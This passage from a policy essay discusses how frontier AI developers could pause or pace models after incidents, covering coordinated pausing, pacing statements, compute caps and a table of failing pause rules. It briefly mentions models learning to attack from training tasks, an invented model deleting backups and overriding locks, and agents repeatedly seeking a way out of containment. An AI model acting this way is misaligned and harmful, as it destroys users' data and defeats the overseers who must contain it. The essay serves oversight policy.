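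In the same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. The paper described four versions, in which companies would act voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, submit to a shared auditor, or pause because the law required it. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, as a particular obstacle.

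The scheme was meant to be triggered by a failed test rather than an incident, but it could apply to both. After an incident, other developers would need at least a rough idea of the cause to know which of their own activities were related. If a model had learned to attack from impossible training tasks, every company using such tasks should check them, but if one company had misconfigured a filter, pausing everyone would achieve little.

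By 2026 most of the discussion had moved from pausing to pacing, or controlling how fast the whole field advances. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. The statement said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

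State lawmakers who had sponsored the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI safety laws wanted the companies to begin without waiting for governments. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a pacing agreement that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify.

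Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt at global coordination. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. This position is compatible with pausing one model after an incident. Coordination could make such pauses easier, because a company that stops for four weeks loses less if its rivals are also moving slowly.

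In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in the lead may lose less from a slowdown than the companies behind it. If competitors could vote on how long a rival stayed offline after an incident, people would likewise suspect them of acting in their own interest. An outside body should make that decision, even if the companies help write the tests.

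There are also serious practical obstacles. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and global competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump. China is the usual reason given for not slowing down, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from or steal. This is plausible for companies that depend on American models, but the effect would shrink as their own research improved.

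Verifying a pause is another problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Their 15% cap would shift computing power from making models more capable to uses such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they think would probably not be enough. Their accounting could also help enforce a pause after an incident. When OpenAI shut down versions of the research model in July 2026, it overlooked one. An auditor with a record of what every cluster was running might have found it sooner.

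Proposals for pacing differ over whether time or evidence should end a delay. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. A fixed wait is easy to verify and requires no theory of what might go wrong, but a dangerous model may be just as dangerous when the wait ends. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, instead describes pacing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* as giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they have to. That is closer to a resumption test, but someone has to judge whether the company has passed.

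Congress may settle part of this question. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The order against Fable 5 showed how much confusion a power to stop a model can cause if nobody says what would allow it to return.

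### How each rule fails

| Rule | How it fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if the model is to blame | The model keeps running while people argue, and the developer gains by blaming something else | Presume that the model contributed |
| Automatic pause with a fixed end | The danger is still there when the time runs out, or the developer avoids setting off the trigger | A resumption test, and triggers from outside |
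| Resume-after-fix | The repair covers only the failure that people saw | Tests that outsiders choose, scaled to severity |
| Stop-until-explained | The pause never ends, or the regulator accepts a convenient explanation | A deadline, and investigators who can run the model |
| Presumption that the model contributed | A sound model stays offline because its developer can't get the evidence to clear it | Power to obtain suppliers' records |
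| Deadline, then containment | The developer waits for the deadline, or the model gets past the barriers | A continuing inquiry, and barriers that leave no route out |
| Protection for prompt disclosure | A careless developer escapes punishment by confessing | Protection from fines only, with the pause and compensation unaffected |
| Coordinated pausing | Companies cheat, or use the agreement to hold back a rival | Outside verification and a decision-maker who isn't a competitor |

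A short automatic pause followed by a test scaled to severity is the best starting point. It stops the harm without an argument about blame, and it doesn't make customers wait months for an answer about a minor fault. For serious incidents it also needs the presumption, so that developers look at the model, and the deadline, so that the search doesn't become an indefinite ban. A developer could get around the presumption by doing nothing until the deadline and then offering containment, so the containment has to be strong enough to justify a restart even if the model is at fault.

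In the invented case of the deleted backups, the model would stop deleting data on day 1. It could resume on day 7 if every customer had a protected second set of backups. Investigators would meanwhile keep testing whether the model overrides locks. If they found that it does, the developer would have to correct it before giving it access to anything without a similar backup.

The same design would have been much stricter for OpenAI's security tests in July 2026. OpenAI could have restarted within days only if it removed every outside connection and protected its own systems from the agents. To keep any outside connection, it would first have had to explain why the agents kept looking for a way out.
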